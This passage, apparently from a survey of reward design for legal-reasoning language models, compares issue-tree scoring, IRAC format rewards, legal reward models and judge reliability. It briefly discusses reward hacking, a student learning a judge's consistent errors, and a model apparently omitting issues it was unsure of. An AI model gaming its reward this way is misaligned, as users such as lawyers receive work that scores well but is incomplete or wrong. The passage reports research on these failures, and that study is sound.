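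To check the verifier, the researchers labelled 160 steps by hand. The verifier agreed with 85.7% of the labels and GPT-4 with a prompt agreed with 83.5%, a difference of three or four steps. The researchers do not say whether the labellers were lawyers.

### Points for each legal issue

The Korean issue lists, which licensed lawyers used to grade explanations with very high agreement, can also serve as a reward. Lee, On and colleagues arranged the issues in each judgment as a tree. In a case where a family sues an insurance company after a death, the court's final order is at the top of the tree, and the question of whether the policy covered the death is below it. That question depends on whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external.

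An explanation can earn up to 10 points. Getting the court's final order right earns 5. The other 5 are divided equally among the underlying issues, with 2 points for mentioning them and 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. With four issues, each is worth 0.5 points for the mention and 0.75 for the right conclusion. An explanation that gets the order right but mentions none of the issues scores 5 points, the same as one that gets every issue right but the order wrong.

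The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on this score. A larger Gemma model graded the explanations during training and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded them in the test, so that the student could not do well just by exploiting one grader's biases. The average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77. A student rewarded only for the final order reached 4.31 and got fewer final orders right than the student rewarded for its reasoning.

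The trained model reached the right conclusion on more issues but mentioned fewer of them. The scoring never deducts points directly for mentioning an issue, but a wrong conclusion on a small issue tends to make the larger conclusion that depends on it wrong too. The researchers think the model learned to leave out issues it was unsure about. Lawyers may not want this tradeoff, since they can correct a wrong conclusion but may never notice a missing issue. Giving a model without this training the relevant statutes and precedents improved both coverage and correctness, so the researchers suggest combining the training with these legal sources.

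This reward has the best legal validation of those described so far. Seven lawyers graded 300 issues in less than 13 hours total, which cost only about $2,400 at roughly $187 an hour. But they graded responses from existing models and did not review the trained student. Agreement with the lawyers also varied greatly with the size of the model that did the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored 0.53 and one with 4 billion scored 0.20. The method also needs cases with a single right outcome, so the researchers excluded those in which the court has discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering.

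### Rewards for form

Checking whether an explanation has the right parts is much easier than checking whether they are true. A 2026 paper, *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought*, introduces IRAC-R1, which first copies a teacher's IRAC explanations and is then rewarded for keeping to that structure. On Bar Exam QA, a set of US bar exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 58.1%, and to 61.5% when the model was also given the passage containing the relevant law.

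The researchers attribute the gain to IRAC, not to step-by-step reasoning in general. If so, the result would be stronger evidence for the format than the earlier bar exam study. But they report a gain in accuracy, and a reward for structure does not distinguish true rules from false ones. An explanation of Sophia's copyright suit could have a perfectly structured "Rule" section that wrongly states that venue is proper where the plaintiff lives.

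*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* combines rewards for form with some rewards for substance. Its first stage changes the supervised loss. It averages the loss over the explanation's tokens and the answer's tokens separately, then weights the two averages. With equal weights, a one-word verdict counts as much as the 80 tokens of explanation before it. This helps the student learn the answer but doesn't check the explanation.

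The second stage is reinforcement learning. A main reward for the task score applies throughout, while six extra rewards are used one at a time. These cover things such as layout, style, whether a cited statute exists and whether it is consistent with the conclusion. If the model's score on a development set stops improving, the program switches off the current extra reward and returns to the best earlier version of the model. This limits reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better. But the program might also drop a reward that improves the reasoning if the development score does not reflect the improvement.

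Most of the gain came from the first stage. On a benchmark of Chinese cases, Qwen3-8B's score for justifying the decision was 0.652 before training, 0.748 after the first stage and 0.751 after the second.

### Reward models for law

A reward model is trained to score responses, often from preference pairs, and can then grade a student's explanations without an answer key. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models for Chinese law, covering style, legal elements and the chain of reasoning. Legal experts helped define the criteria. Fixed rules and a language model scored responses, which the researchers then made into preference pairs.

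The style score measures how closely a text resembles real judgments in features such as vocabulary and sentence length, so a false statement in good legal prose loses no points. The chain score includes "correctness", but the rubric defines this as whether each step "serves an appropriate reasoning function", so a step that states the wrong rule might still count as correct if a statement of the rule belongs at that point.

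The researchers tested the chain reward on Chinese injury and damage cases. A language model graded seven parts of each response. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on two of those parts and its overall score.

| Training | Statutes | Judgment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 26.5 | 53.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.4 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| DPO on preference pairs | 42.8 | 27.8 | 54.5 |
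| Reinforcement learning, answer reward | 37.9 | 37.6 | 55.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model | 39.6 | 38.5 | 56.4 |

The reward model gave the best overall score, but only 0.4 points above supervised fine-tuning. Final judgments improved by 12 points over the untrained model, while the score for the statutes behind them fell. Only DPO raised the statute score, and it barely improved the judgments. The reward model for legal elements had a larger effect, raising the average on five other tasks from 60.6 after supervised fine-tuning to 66.7. Those tasks are scored on answers, such as the charge or the length of the sentence. The main experiments do not compare any of the three rewards with lawyers' ratings.

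Reward models can also learn the wrong criterion from the pairs of responses they are trained on. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, wanted models to prefer answers that the supplied documents support, and refusals when the documents do not contain the answer. Refusals are usually much shorter than answers, so a model can learn to judge responses by length instead of quality. Training on the original pairs, which came from questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, raised one model's accuracy at picking the better response from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar, training raised it to 81.8%.

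Language models labelled these pairs, and the researchers left validation by legal experts to future work. They also did not test whether the trained models write better answers, which may be a different skill from recognizing a good legal argument. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, LegalOne-8B, a model trained for legal tasks, had no clear advantage in choosing between legal responses. It picked the better one 74.7% of the time, slightly less often than the general model Qwen3-8B but much more often than two other general models of similar size.

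### How reliable a reward has to be

Model judges given a detailed rubric agree with lawyers fairly often. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts scored responses to 50 open-ended legal tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter judge agreed with them on 79.4% of the individual points on average (a kappa of 0.59). The researchers consider this good enough for large-scale evaluation.

Training requires a more reliable judge than benchmarking does. A benchmark averages many scores, so those that are too high and too low partly cancel out. In reinforcement learning, the student keeps changing toward whatever scores well, so it learns the judge's consistent mistakes. If the judge accepts forum-selection clauses as choice-of-law clauses, its scores won't teach the student to distinguish them.

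The choice of judge can therefore change the student. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the results varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. The method that worked gave more weight to confident judges and left out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. In law, leaving out those responses would probably also remove many of the questions on which experts disagree, so the student would get little practice on them.

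Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a reward can improve legal reasoning, because their experts rated the student's explanations before and after reinforcement learning. The reward covered legal correctness, completeness and consistency between the four steps, from the facts to the sentence. After this training, the student wrote more satisfactory steps of all four kinds.

The gap between the accuracy of the answers and that of the reasoning also narrowed somewhat. Before reinforcement learning, the experts rejected a reasoning step in at least about a third of the cases where the charge was right. Afterwards, they did so in at least 16 of 93 such cases, or about one in six.
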